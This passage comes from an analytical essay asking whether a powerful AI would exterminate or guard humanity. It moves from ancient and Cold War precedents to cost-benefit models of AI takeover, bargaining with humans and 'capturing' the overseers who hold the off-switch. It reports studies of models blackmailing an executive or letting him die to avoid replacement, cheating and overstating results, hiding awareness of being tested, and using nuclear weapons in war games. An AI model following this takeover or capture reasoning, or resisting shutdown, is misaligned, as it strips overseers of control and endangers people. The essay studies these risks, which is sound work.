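Diodotus won narrowly, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre. Athens still executed the men it considered most responsible, a little over 1,000 according to Thucydides's text, though some scholars suspect a copying error in that number. Athens also pulled down the city's walls and took its ships, which made the city much less dangerous.

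The survivors turned out to be valuable. Athens divided most of the island's farmland into plots and assigned 2,700 of them to Athenian citizens. The Lesbians went on working the land and paid each owner two minas of silver a year. That came to 90 talents (at 60 minas to the talent), compared with about 600 in tribute from the whole empire. Mytilene revolted again in 412 BC and Athens quickly recaptured it, so the remaining danger was real but fairly small. Diodotus seems to have been right that sparing the Mytileneans was in Athens's interest.

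Self-interest may not have saved the Mytileneans. Thucydides writes that the Athenians reopened the question because the order had begun to seem cruel. Diodotus may have given a practical reason to voters who already wanted to be merciful. Thucydides also admits that he wrote the speeches in his history partly to suit each occasion, so the argument may owe as much to him as to Diodotus.

Eleven years later Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that Spartan colonists had settled. Melos had kept out of the Athenian empire and was no military danger to it. In Thucydides's account, the Athenian envoys explained that their subjects would take the island's independence as a sign of Athenian weakness. They said they would rather rule the Melians than destroy them, since both sides would gain. The Melians refused to submit, trusting in the gods and in help from Sparta,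 which did not come. When they surrendered after a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and later sent 500 settlers.

Athens had little need to kill the Melians to protect itself from them, since a small island without walls or weapons would have been easy to hold. The Melians could also have paid tribute, which Athens had assessed at 15 talents a year in 425 BC, though the settlers could replace at least part of that. If the killing served Athens's security at all, it did so by frightening other cities, which was Cleon's argument. Diodotus's advice might not have saved the Melians, because he wanted to give rebels a reason to surrender early and the Melians had surrendered late. Thucydides reports no debate about their fate, so nobody knows what reasons the Athenians gave each other.

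The risk of a hostile reaction from outsiders seemed low at the time, but it had not disappeared. In 405 BC Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet. The historian Xenophon writes that nobody in Athens slept that night, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Two of Sparta's allies, Corinth and Thebes, wanted to destroy Athens. Sparta refused, saying that it would not enslave a city that had served Greece so well against the Persians. Athens was thus another feared enemy that its conqueror spared. The Spartan commander Lysander also returned the surviving Melians to their island.

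### Rome and Carthage

By 149 BC Rome was much stronger than Carthage, a trading city near modern Tunis. Rome had defeated Carthage in 201 BC after a long war in which the Carthaginian general Hannibal ravaged Italy. The peace treaty left Carthage ten warships, forbade it to fight without Rome's permission and made it pay 200 talents a year for fifty years. Those payments ended around 151 BC, so Carthage became less valuable to Rome shortly before Rome decided to destroy it.

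The elderly senator Cato had seen for himself that Carthage had recovered its wealth, and this alarmed him. He repeatedly told the Senate that Carthage must be destroyed. His opponent Scipio Nasica reportedly answered that Romans needed an enemy to fear, because fear kept them disciplined. If so, he was arguing that Carthage's survival was useful to Rome for a reason other than silver.

Rome's stated reason for war was that Carthage had broken the treaty by fighting Masinissa, a neighbouring king and Roman ally who kept seizing Carthaginian land. The Greek historian Polybius, who was with the Roman army when the city fell, writes that the Senate had decided on war long before but wanted a pretext that would satisfy foreign opinion. He adds that disagreement over how other states would react nearly made the Senate give up the war. The Romans therefore considered the foreign reaction but went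 to war anyway.

Carthage surrendered without a battle. It gave Rome 300 children of its leading families as hostages and then handed over its weapons, which ancient writers put at 200,000 sets of armour and 2,000 catapults. The Roman consuls only then ordered the inhabitants to leave the city, so that Rome could demolish it, and to settle at least 15 kilometres from the sea. Carthage lived by sea trade, so this move would have come close to destroying it as a community. The Carthaginians refused, made new weapons and held out for three years.

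Rome therefore began by demanding the Carthaginians' removal rather than by killing them en masse. It seems to have expected a disarmed city to obey, and it badly underestimated the resistance, the kind of mistake Diodotus had warned about. The Carthaginians gave up almost everything in the belief that submission would save their city, then fought to the end when they learned it would not.

When the Romans broke into Carthage, they killed people from house to house for six days. About 50,000 survivors then surrendered, according to the historian Appian, and Rome sold them as slaves. The sale bears on Rome's motive, because slaves scattered across the Mediterranean could not rebuild Carthage. Killing them would have made Rome no safer, and Rome would have lost the money from selling them. Rome also spared Utica, a nearby city, also of Phoenician origin, that had changed sides in time. The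 historian Ben Kiernan has called the destruction of Carthage the first genocide. "Extermination" describes what Rome did to the city as a community much better than its treatment of everyone who shared the Carthaginians' language and customs.

Destroying Carthage probably served Rome no better than guarding it. Masinissa was already watching the city with little Roman effort, and after handing over its weapons Carthage had almost no chance of winning a war. But Romans remembered Hannibal and could imagine an enormous loss. Cato's policy made sense to anyone who thought Carthage had a fair chance of reviving decades later, though we can't tell how much of his own estimate came from calculation and how much from hatred. Polybius reports that some Greeks at the time praised Rome for removing a permanent danger, while others objected that Carthage had obeyed every order up to the last one.

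### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who directed the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unreliable country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. Neither proposed exterminating the Soviet population, though an atomic war would have killed a great many people.

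Like the forecast about AI, this argument was about what an enemy might build. An opponent who was tolerable in 1946 could be deadly ten years later. The United States also had little to lose economically from Soviet deaths, since the two countries traded little. In the rule, *v* was therefore low and *L* was potentially huge. If only those two values had mattered, the United States should have attacked.

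The United States had less of an advantage than the word "monopoly" suggests. It had about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, whose people and industries Washington wanted to protect. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to seriously slow its army's advance into Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

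Such a war would not have removed the need for a guard either. The Soviet Union would still have had scientists and uranium, and it would have wanted a bomb much more. To be sure that it never built one, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world or attack it again every few years. Under the rule, killing saves all of *m* and *qL*, but an attack here would have saved only part of them and caused great losses.

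Delay also seemed safer than it was. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, so Americans who accepted the estimate had less reason to hurry. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

American officials gave moral reasons as well as practical ones. NSC-68, a secret 1950 strategy review written after the monopoly had ended, rejected preventive war on both grounds. It warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and doubted that atomic bombing alone would make the Soviet leaders give in. In a broadcast that September, President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. If either kind of reason would have been enough on its own, we can't tell from the decision which one restrained the United States. The decision also doesn't show what Americans would have done if they could have removed the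 Soviet threat permanently and with little loss to themselves.

The two acts of restraint therefore give a skeptic only limited support. Athens spared most of the Mytileneans and the United States declined to attack the Soviet Union, but killing did not look worthwhile in either case, so an indifferent agent might well have made the same choice. The two acts of destruction give defenders of the forecast similarly limited support, because Melos and Carthage posed little danger once they had surrendered, and a state interested only in protecting itself from them could have guarded them with little effort.

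## Whether a powerful AI would find killing the cheapest way to be safe

The rule for the king and the captured port also applies to an AI with humanity at its mercy. If the AI considers only its own interest, killing everyone is better for it than guarding them when *c* + *v* < *m* + *qL*. In this formula, *c* is the value of the resources needed to kill everyone, *v* is what living humans are worth to the AI, and *m* is the value of the resources needed to guard them. The chance that they defeat the guard, for instance by building a rival AI, is *q*, and *L* is what the AI would then lose.

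For a powerful AI, *L* and *v* could both favour killing. *L* could be enormous, because an AI that planned to use the resources of many star systems could lose all of them. *v* could be close to zero if, as If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues, a superintelligence would solve almost every problem better without people. One of its examples is chess, where a human and a machine playing as a team now do worse than the machine alone.

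Greater power lowers both sides of the rule. It lowers *c* because a stronger AI can kill people with less effort and less risk, and it lowers *m* and *q* because a stronger AI can guard people more easily and has less to fear from them. If a superintelligence could easily wipe us out, the left side is small, but the right side may be small too, and the AI's choice depends on which is smaller.

### An AI that has already won

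Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humans would be easier than guarding them, because they would do their best to defeat any surveillance. In reply, Christiano accepts that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but he thinks the advantage would be negligible for a very powerful one. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he writes, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion.

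Carl Shulman, a researcher who took Christiano's side, thought an AI could assign several superintelligent police to guard each human without using much more resources than the humans' own bodies use. The same police could run the humans' habitat and control its technology. They would just be more copies of the software and robots that protected everything else the AI owned.

Rough arithmetic supports him. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8.1 billion people use about 800 billion watts. If their guards used a hundred times as much, that would be only about a fifth of a trillionth of the sun's output. People also need farmland and sunlight, but the whole Earth catches about half a billionth of the sun's light.

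Soares and Christiano could both be right. In an example with invented figures, an AI would lose everything it will ever have if humans revolted successfully. Unguarded humans have a one-in-a-million chance of success, and each trillionth of its resources that the AI devotes to guards divides that chance by ten. The AI does best to devote about six trillionths, which leaves a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. The guards and the remaining risk together take an expected seven trillionths of its resources. If killing everyone would use one trillionth and living humans are worth nothing to the AI, killing them saves it six trillionths.

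A perfectly indifferent AI that calculated exactly would kill people to save seven trillionths of its resources, just as it would to save half of them. But it would let people live if it valued their survival at least that much. This argument doesn't establish whether real systems would.

The AI might also have selfish reasons to keep people alive. Shulman objected that Soares had left out humans' possible value for trade and science, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond to the killing. When killing people and sparing them differ by only a few trillionths, such reasons could be enough for an AI to spare people even if it cared about no one. Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he counted that as death. He thought it unlikely that humanity would survive confined to the solar system and held to a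 low level of technology. Shulman thought an AI could avoid even those restrictions using few resources.

An AI would have options besides killing people and watching their every move, however. Athens pulled down Mytilene's walls, and an AI could similarly dismantle every chip factory and data centre it didn't control. People without advanced chips would need years to build a rival, and their guards would have much less to look for. People would be left poor and powerless, but the AI would have removed most of the danger Soares describes without killing them.

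Christiano's fractions are tiny because they count everything the AI will eventually own. In its first years it would own much less, and people would be using a good deal of it. He accounts for this by estimating how long the AI would have to delay its expansion to keep the Earth habitable, and guesses closer to a month than a year. An AI with no competitors would lose almost nothing by waiting a month. If several AIs were fighting each other, though, one that moved a few days faster might end up with a much larger share of everything. Christiano thinks such competition is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubts that the fighting would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

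In that race, the AIs would fear each other, and humans would die because protecting them would take time. The human parallel is a village in the path of two armies, rather than a minority that its government fears.

Real agents also neglect very small gains. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He raises this as a reason why an AI that cared slightly about humans might still fail to protect them. For the same reason, an AI might not bother to kill people for a tiny gain in security. But people could still die if the AI's factories ruined their environment.

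### An AI that still has to fight

If an AI about as powerful as humanity tried to kill everyone, it might fail and provoke people into destroying it. It also couldn't reliably guard billions of people. It might do better to make a deal, an option the rule leaves out.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines this case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He assumes that the AI's goals conflict with ours, that it can anticipate other people's decisions, and that it has roughly human-level power. He excludes vastly stronger systems because they would lose so little in a conflict with us that they would have no reason to negotiate, and a model of strategy would no longer apply.

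Goldstein uses the *bargaining model of war*, which political scientists developed to explain wars between states. Two sides can agree on how to divide some resources or fight for all of them, but fighting destroys some of them. Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of the resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the original total from fighting (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4), so any division that gives each side between 40% and 60% is better for both than war.

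If the AI would win a war with probability *p* and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of what is at stake, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and humans (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so both sides can always do better by avoiding war and sharing the *d* it would have destroyed. Barnett's argument that rational parties would rather trade than fight relies on the same reasoning. Wars happen anyway, and Goldstein argues that some of their usual causes would be especially strong between humans and AI.

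One reason two sides may fail to reach a peaceful deal is that they disagree about who would win a war, often because each has private information about its own strength. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources and the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will refuse any share below 64%. If humans put their own chance at 70%, they will refuse any share below 56%. Those demands add up to 120%, so no division can satisfy both.

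Goldstein expects disagreements like this because nobody has fought such a war before, and benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory. Humans can't see how an AI reaches its decisions, and the AI may weigh evidence very differently from us. Either side may also bluff. Some people may assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool. That amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 100%, so they would see no reason to bargain.

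War can also break out between two sides that agree about the odds, if the odds are about to change. Suppose humans and an AI have the same resources to divide in each of two years. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90% chance next year. War destroys a fifth of each year's resources, and whoever wins a war this year keeps what is left in both years. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of a year's resources in each year, or 144% in total. If they keep the peace, the AI could let them have everything this year, but next year it would demand at least 72%, because it could expect that much from war. Humans would then get at most 28% next year and 128% in total, so they do better to attack now.

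The AI could promise to be generous next year to prevent this war, but nobody could enforce the promise once the AI was stronger. If it expects humans to attack, it also has a reason to strike first. Goldstein's human examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thinks AI could shift power much faster than states have experienced, because systems improve as developers add computing power and data, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves.

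Some bargains between humans and an AI would themselves shift the balance of power. Agreeing to keep an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, while agreeing to let the AI improve itself would weaken humans. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a small improvement would make the AI a little stronger.

These problems explain why fighting might start, but the number of deaths depends on whether the two sides can limit the fighting. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that chose limited war gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by choosing the kind of war it expects the other to choose.

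Human enemies often coordinate on limits that both can recognise, such as a border, a river or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These limits usually work because each side has something similar to lose, as knights who ransomed each other did. An AI may have no civilians, cities or prisoners for humans to spare in return. Its data centres may also be in human cities, where humans could hardly attack them without killing their own people. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could have a front line.

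None of this shows that a victorious AI would kill the survivors. It would then be in the same position as the dominant AI, with easier ways to control them. Most of the danger from a weaker AI comes from the fighting. Christiano suggests that such an AI might carry out threats to make humans back down, or find it hard to be sure of its safety while they lived. It might also need people's help. Greenblatt notes that an AI could have reason to kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while.

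### A peace that people might not survive

Even if humans and an AI reached a settlement, the terms could be terrible for humans. The AI would not accept less than it expected to get by fighting. Suppose it had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy a thousandth of the resources. It could expect about 98.9% of the resources from fighting, so humans could get at most about 1.1% in a settlement.

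A settlement that left humans with 1% of the Earth could be rational for both sides and still leave most people without enough food. Farming now takes up about a third of the world's land. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, today's population would cover more than 4% of that land. If the economy later grew vastly larger, 1% of it might keep everyone in comfort, but people would have to survive until then.

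Humans could improve their terms by threatening to destroy things the AI wanted, but only while they could do serious damage. An AI that was growing stronger would have reason to spread out its equipment and then renegotiate. The economic argument for peace is therefore more reassuring about whether there would be a war than about how people would live without one.

### How many people would die

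Forecasts of an AI takeover are not necessarily forecasts of extermination. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports a lecture in Toronto that November in which Christiano warned of a high risk of takeover within three years. He put the odds at roughly 50% if development continued as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

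Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He considered separately whether people would die, and thought it reasonably likely that many would, either during the transition or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. But he considered a takeover terrible even if everyone survived, because it would end human self-determination.

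He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). But people could die in such an accident without any AI deciding that they were a threat. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that within a year people will be dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. This figure includes enslavement, which is an alternative to killing, so it doesn't show which of the two an AI would choose.

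Christiano's warning stops at an AI takeover, and Greenblatt's estimates assume that one has happened. He expects about half of the people now alive to die as a result. His 25% chance of extinction accounts for about half of those deaths. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which accounts for roughly the other half.

Killing to win or keep power accounts for only about 4 of those 25 percentage points of extinction risk, though for a much larger share of the deaths. He also counts deaths in the fighting and in failed takeover attempts in this category. He doesn't separately estimate killing people after a victory because of what they might do later, but he thinks such killing could help an AI that was not yet fully dominant and still felt somewhat threatened.

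In 2026 another commentator, Levin, argued that Greenblatt's middle range, where an AI kills a large fraction of people but not everyone, is much less likely than it seems. Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in something like a zoo. These figures include futures without a takeover, so they are not directly comparable to Greenblatt's. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

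Levin's main reason is that humans would fight back. People who saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. On this view, an AI with no initial interest in killing people could acquire a security motive for killing them by destroying their environment. Some of the deaths that Greenblatt attributes to industry would then be killings for security.

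Levin adds that human defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Levin also compares the range of outcomes to plane crashes. About half of fatal airline accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around 50% of the people on board, because only a narrow range of impacts is severe enough to kill many passengers but mild enough to spare many others.

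The comparison with a plane crash is weaker for killing that an agent can stop. Nobody can halt a crash partway through, but people who commit mass killings often stop with most of the group alive, as they did in many of the atrocities that Conley and Hazlett studied. An AI that had broken human resistance could stop too, if it could guard the survivors as easily as Shulman thinks. Levin partly answers this by doubting that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully, since today's AI systems tend to defy humans when behaving irrationally or acting out a malicious character. Such an AI might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, but that killing wouldn't be purely instrumental.

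### Capturing the people who hold the switch

Very few of the people an AI might kill have any power to stop it. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people at leading AI laboratories and their regulators hold that power, or about one person in 400,000. The rest of humanity supplies much of what the AI needs, including electricity, hardware, repairs and money. If the AI killed everyone to escape the control of that small minority, it would lose all of this support.

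The AI could instead leave those 20,000 people in their jobs and keep them from ever using their power against it, perhaps by controlling what they learned, making it hard for them to act together, or limiting their choices. The off-switch would still work, but nobody would press it. Clark calls this capture and distinguishes it from earned trust, in which overseers can see accurately what the AI is doing and decide for themselves to leave it running.

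Clark's earlier example, in which the risk of a shutdown cut what an AI could expect from 100 units of its goal to 90, can show why capture might be the better choice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the things humans supply are worth 30 units. Killing everyone would leave the AI with at most 70, even if it were free and certain to succeed. An attempt at capture costs 1 unit and has a 60% chance of recovering 8. There is also a 2% chance that the overseers notice and shut the AI down, which would cost it the 90 units it expected. The AI can then expect

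90 + 0.6 × 8 − 1 − 0.02 × 90 = 92.

This is slightly better for the AI than leaving the overseers alone. If the chance of discovery were 5% instead of 2%, the result would be 89.3, and the AI would do better to accept their control. Clark doesn't predict which option would be better in practice, because nobody can yet measure the real values.

He does point out that employees, companies and government contractors face a similar choice. They almost never try to kill the people who can overrule them, but they often make themselves hard to replace, lobby, hide information or gain influence over their regulators. For an AI working inside human institutions, this is a better comparison than a king outside a captured city. It supports the skeptic's doubts about killing but gives little reason to think that humans would keep control.

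Good intentions towards humanity might not prevent capture either. An AI whose goal was the total welfare of all people would have no reason to exterminate them. But if manipulation harmed only the overseers, even the complete loss of their welfare would reduce the total by about 2.5 parts in a million. Almost any real gain from capture would outweigh that loss. Clark notes that this result fails if the goal forbids manipulating anyone, or if it counts losing control over how they are governed as a harm to everyone.

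The 30 units that protected humanity in the example would shrink as the AI learned to supply itself. Once they reached zero, killing everyone could in principle recover all 10 units the AI expected to lose. Even then, it might prefer to copy itself to computers humans didn't control, which would make the off-switch irrelevant without attacking anyone. Clark expects copying to be harder to detect than an attempt to kill people, though the AI would have to pay for its own power and hardware.

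An AI that escaped in this way would still face Soares's problem, because the people it left behind could build a rival. Capture would deal with that better, at least for a time, because the people who hold the switch include many of those who could build the next superintelligence. The AI would still have to watch for new laboratories, but it would have far fewer people to monitor than if it watched all of humanity.

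## Whether AI systems would be indifferent to human lives

If sparing humanity would take only a few trillionths of an AI's resources, as Christiano argued, then even slight concern for people could save them. The reply to the skeptic therefore works only if AI systems have almost no concern for human lives. The powerful systems in the forecast don't exist yet, but developers will probably build them with methods that grew out of today's, and experiments on today's systems give some idea of what those methods produce.

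Developers make a system such as Claude or ChatGPT in two main stages. In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, which pushes it towards behaving as people do. In *post-training*, developers turn this predictor into a useful assistant. They do much of this through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that earned a high reward. This pushes the model towards whatever gets results.

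### Machines that imitate people

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an AI trained only to imitate humans would very likely not wipe out humanity. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept its extinction if they did. An AI that took total control and then let everyone die would be imitating humans very badly on both counts, so training it to be indistinguishable from a human should steer it away from doing so. Cohen and Hutter also answer six counterarguments. Most of these suppose that some part of the imitator would take control of its behaviour to pursue its own goals, which they consider implausible.

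Their point about total control has the same weakness as the skeptic's point about extermination, since people may have lacked the ability rather than the wish. One online commenter raised this objection, saying he would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, given the chance. Another replied that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth long before they reach that amount, and that a good imitator would too. The objection is weaker against the claim about extinction. The first commenter was fairly confident that most people would not want to cause it, though he pointed out that nobody has ever been in a position to find out.

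A perfect imitator would also be no safer than the people it imitated. Governments that feared a group have often killed thousands of its members, and an AI that imitated their officials might do the same. The human record, including its worst parts, would be good evidence of how such an AI would behave.

However, few developers want a pure imitator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that there is no reason to expect one to become more capable than the people it copies. Cohen and Hutter do not extend their argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They think a sufficiently competent agent of this kind would probably cause human extinction under plausible conditions.

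Today's models combine imitation with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly penalize a model for straying too far from the imitator that pre-training produced. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this penalty might not preserve the imitator's human restraints. The penalty, called the KL divergence, measures how much evidence an observer could expect to get that the actions came from the new model rather than the imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't predict with certainty what a human would do, so it assigns some probability to many actions that no human would take. Reinforcement learning can therefore favor those actions without incurring a large penalty.

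Suppose that something unprecedented happens and the imitator assigns an illustrative one-in-a-million probability to the human doing whatever earns the most reward from then on. A model that did this would incur a total penalty of at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, however long it continued. If its developers allowed a penalty that large, the model could abandon human restraint completely. More training data would help very little, because something simple and unprecedented always happens eventually.

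Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model by reinforcement learning and found that it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, as they had predicted. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they think the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full failure. They propose an imitator that asks for help when unsure, but an exact version would need an impractical amount of computation.

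### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Thorstad accepts that developers will sometimes reward the wrong thing, but he thinks language models understand morality too well for this to lead to catastrophe. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run medical trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

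Thorstad gives a similar answer to the worry that a goal learned in one setting may go wrong in another. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from more varied situations, and he says that no known example comes close to the disregard for humanity that the forecast requires.

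These answers show that a model knows the norm, but it could still break it, so how it behaves when it can act is better evidence. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the training meant to make Anthropic's Claude 4 models harmless consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models working with software tools. In one test, a model called blackmailing an executive an "ethical gray area", reasoned that being shut down would end its service to American interests, and went ahead with the blackmail.

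Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for breaking a norm it understands. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and then write reports that convince reviewers the work succeeded, occasionally even reviewers told to look for that exact kind of cheating. We would expect such behaviour if training rewarded work for looking successful. Overstating results is far less serious than killing anyone, but it suggests that knowing right from wrong doesn't stop a model from breaking a norm that gets in the way of reward.

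Some people who worry about AI don't think that current models are indifferent to human lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is very worried about future systems but considers most current models pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus, an older model, would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want. He considers the choice close but would probably pick Claude.

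### Breeding and role-play

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, argues that people who fear AI are projecting their own evolved drives onto it. Natural selection made staying alive a precondition of everything else an animal does. AI developers, by contrast, act more like breeders of domestic animals, deciding which systems "reproduce" and selecting for friendliness and obedience. Boudry expects AI systems to develop a ruthless drive to survive only if they compete without human supervision, or escape and multiply in the wild.

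He also thinks that the goals of AI systems can be much narrower than the forecast assumes. Real chess programs, unlike Omohundro's imagined chess robot, don't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate, because their goals cover only the current game. Boudry would give every AI goals that apply only while it is running and are always subject to further instructions.

If he is right about goals, indifference to human lives would be much less dangerous. An AI that didn't mind being switched off would have no reason to kill the people who might do it, whether or not it cared about them. But developers can't write such a goal directly into a language model. They have to produce it by rewarding behaviour, and like breeders, they can select only for what they notice, so if they believe overstated reports, they will reward overstatement.

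Boudry also argues that AI systems were role-playing in experiments where they seemed to fight for their survival. A language model is very good at continuing a story, so a model in a story about office intrigue will do what scheming characters do.

### The blackmail and server-room tests

Anthropic's 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment* describes the best-known of these experiments. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of email agent at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model's goal was to promote American interests. It learned from the company's emails that an executive with different priorities planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over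 goals, the models almost never blackmailed him.

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert would have brought help, but the model could cancel it. Its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. Most of the models were willing to cancel the alert and let him die.

This is close to purely instrumental killing, since the models' only conflict with the man was over what he was about to do. It is weaker evidence on whether an AI would prefer killing to milder measures, because the researchers deliberately left the models few options other than failing at their goal or doing harm. A powerful AI would have many ways to control the people it feared.

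Boudry calls the blackmail setup ludicrous. Every detail pointed towards blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the coming shutdown as if a friend were facing execution. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The 96% blackmail rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real workplace.

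The behaviour could still do harm even if it is role-play. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If it had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction, we would expect the opposite. And a model that plays a killer while controlling a real alarm system would still leave a man to die. Boudry himself says that role-play which works like deception is reason enough to keep today's agents away from people's emails and bank accounts.

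Some misbehaviour has also occurred outside such tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other systems have attacked the computers of real people and organisations and tried to cover up forbidden actions; none of these incidents involved killing.

Newer models do much better on the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 showed none of the bad behaviour. But low scores are hard to interpret when models can recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, but according to a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it had realised they were tests. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into words and found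 cases where it believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

### Simulated nuclear crises

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nuclear crises are a good place to look for inherited restraint. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another.

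Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79%, and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Nuclear threats usually provoked the other side instead of making it back down. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to surrender, but none made any in 329 turns, even when losing badly.

The models were much more reluctant to choose all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini did so deliberately, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the game's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices to the maximum. All three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold, and GPT-5.2 often stressed that its strikes would hit only military targets. So the models had picked up some of the human reluctance, but it was easily overcome. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time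 in games without a deadline, but in every game with one.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They asked eight models to advise a government in 76 crises by choosing one of five options, from no escalation to a nuclear strike. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a strike most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. One reason Payne found more nuclear use is that his games averaged about 16 turns, and a strike on any turn counted as nuclear use for the whole game.

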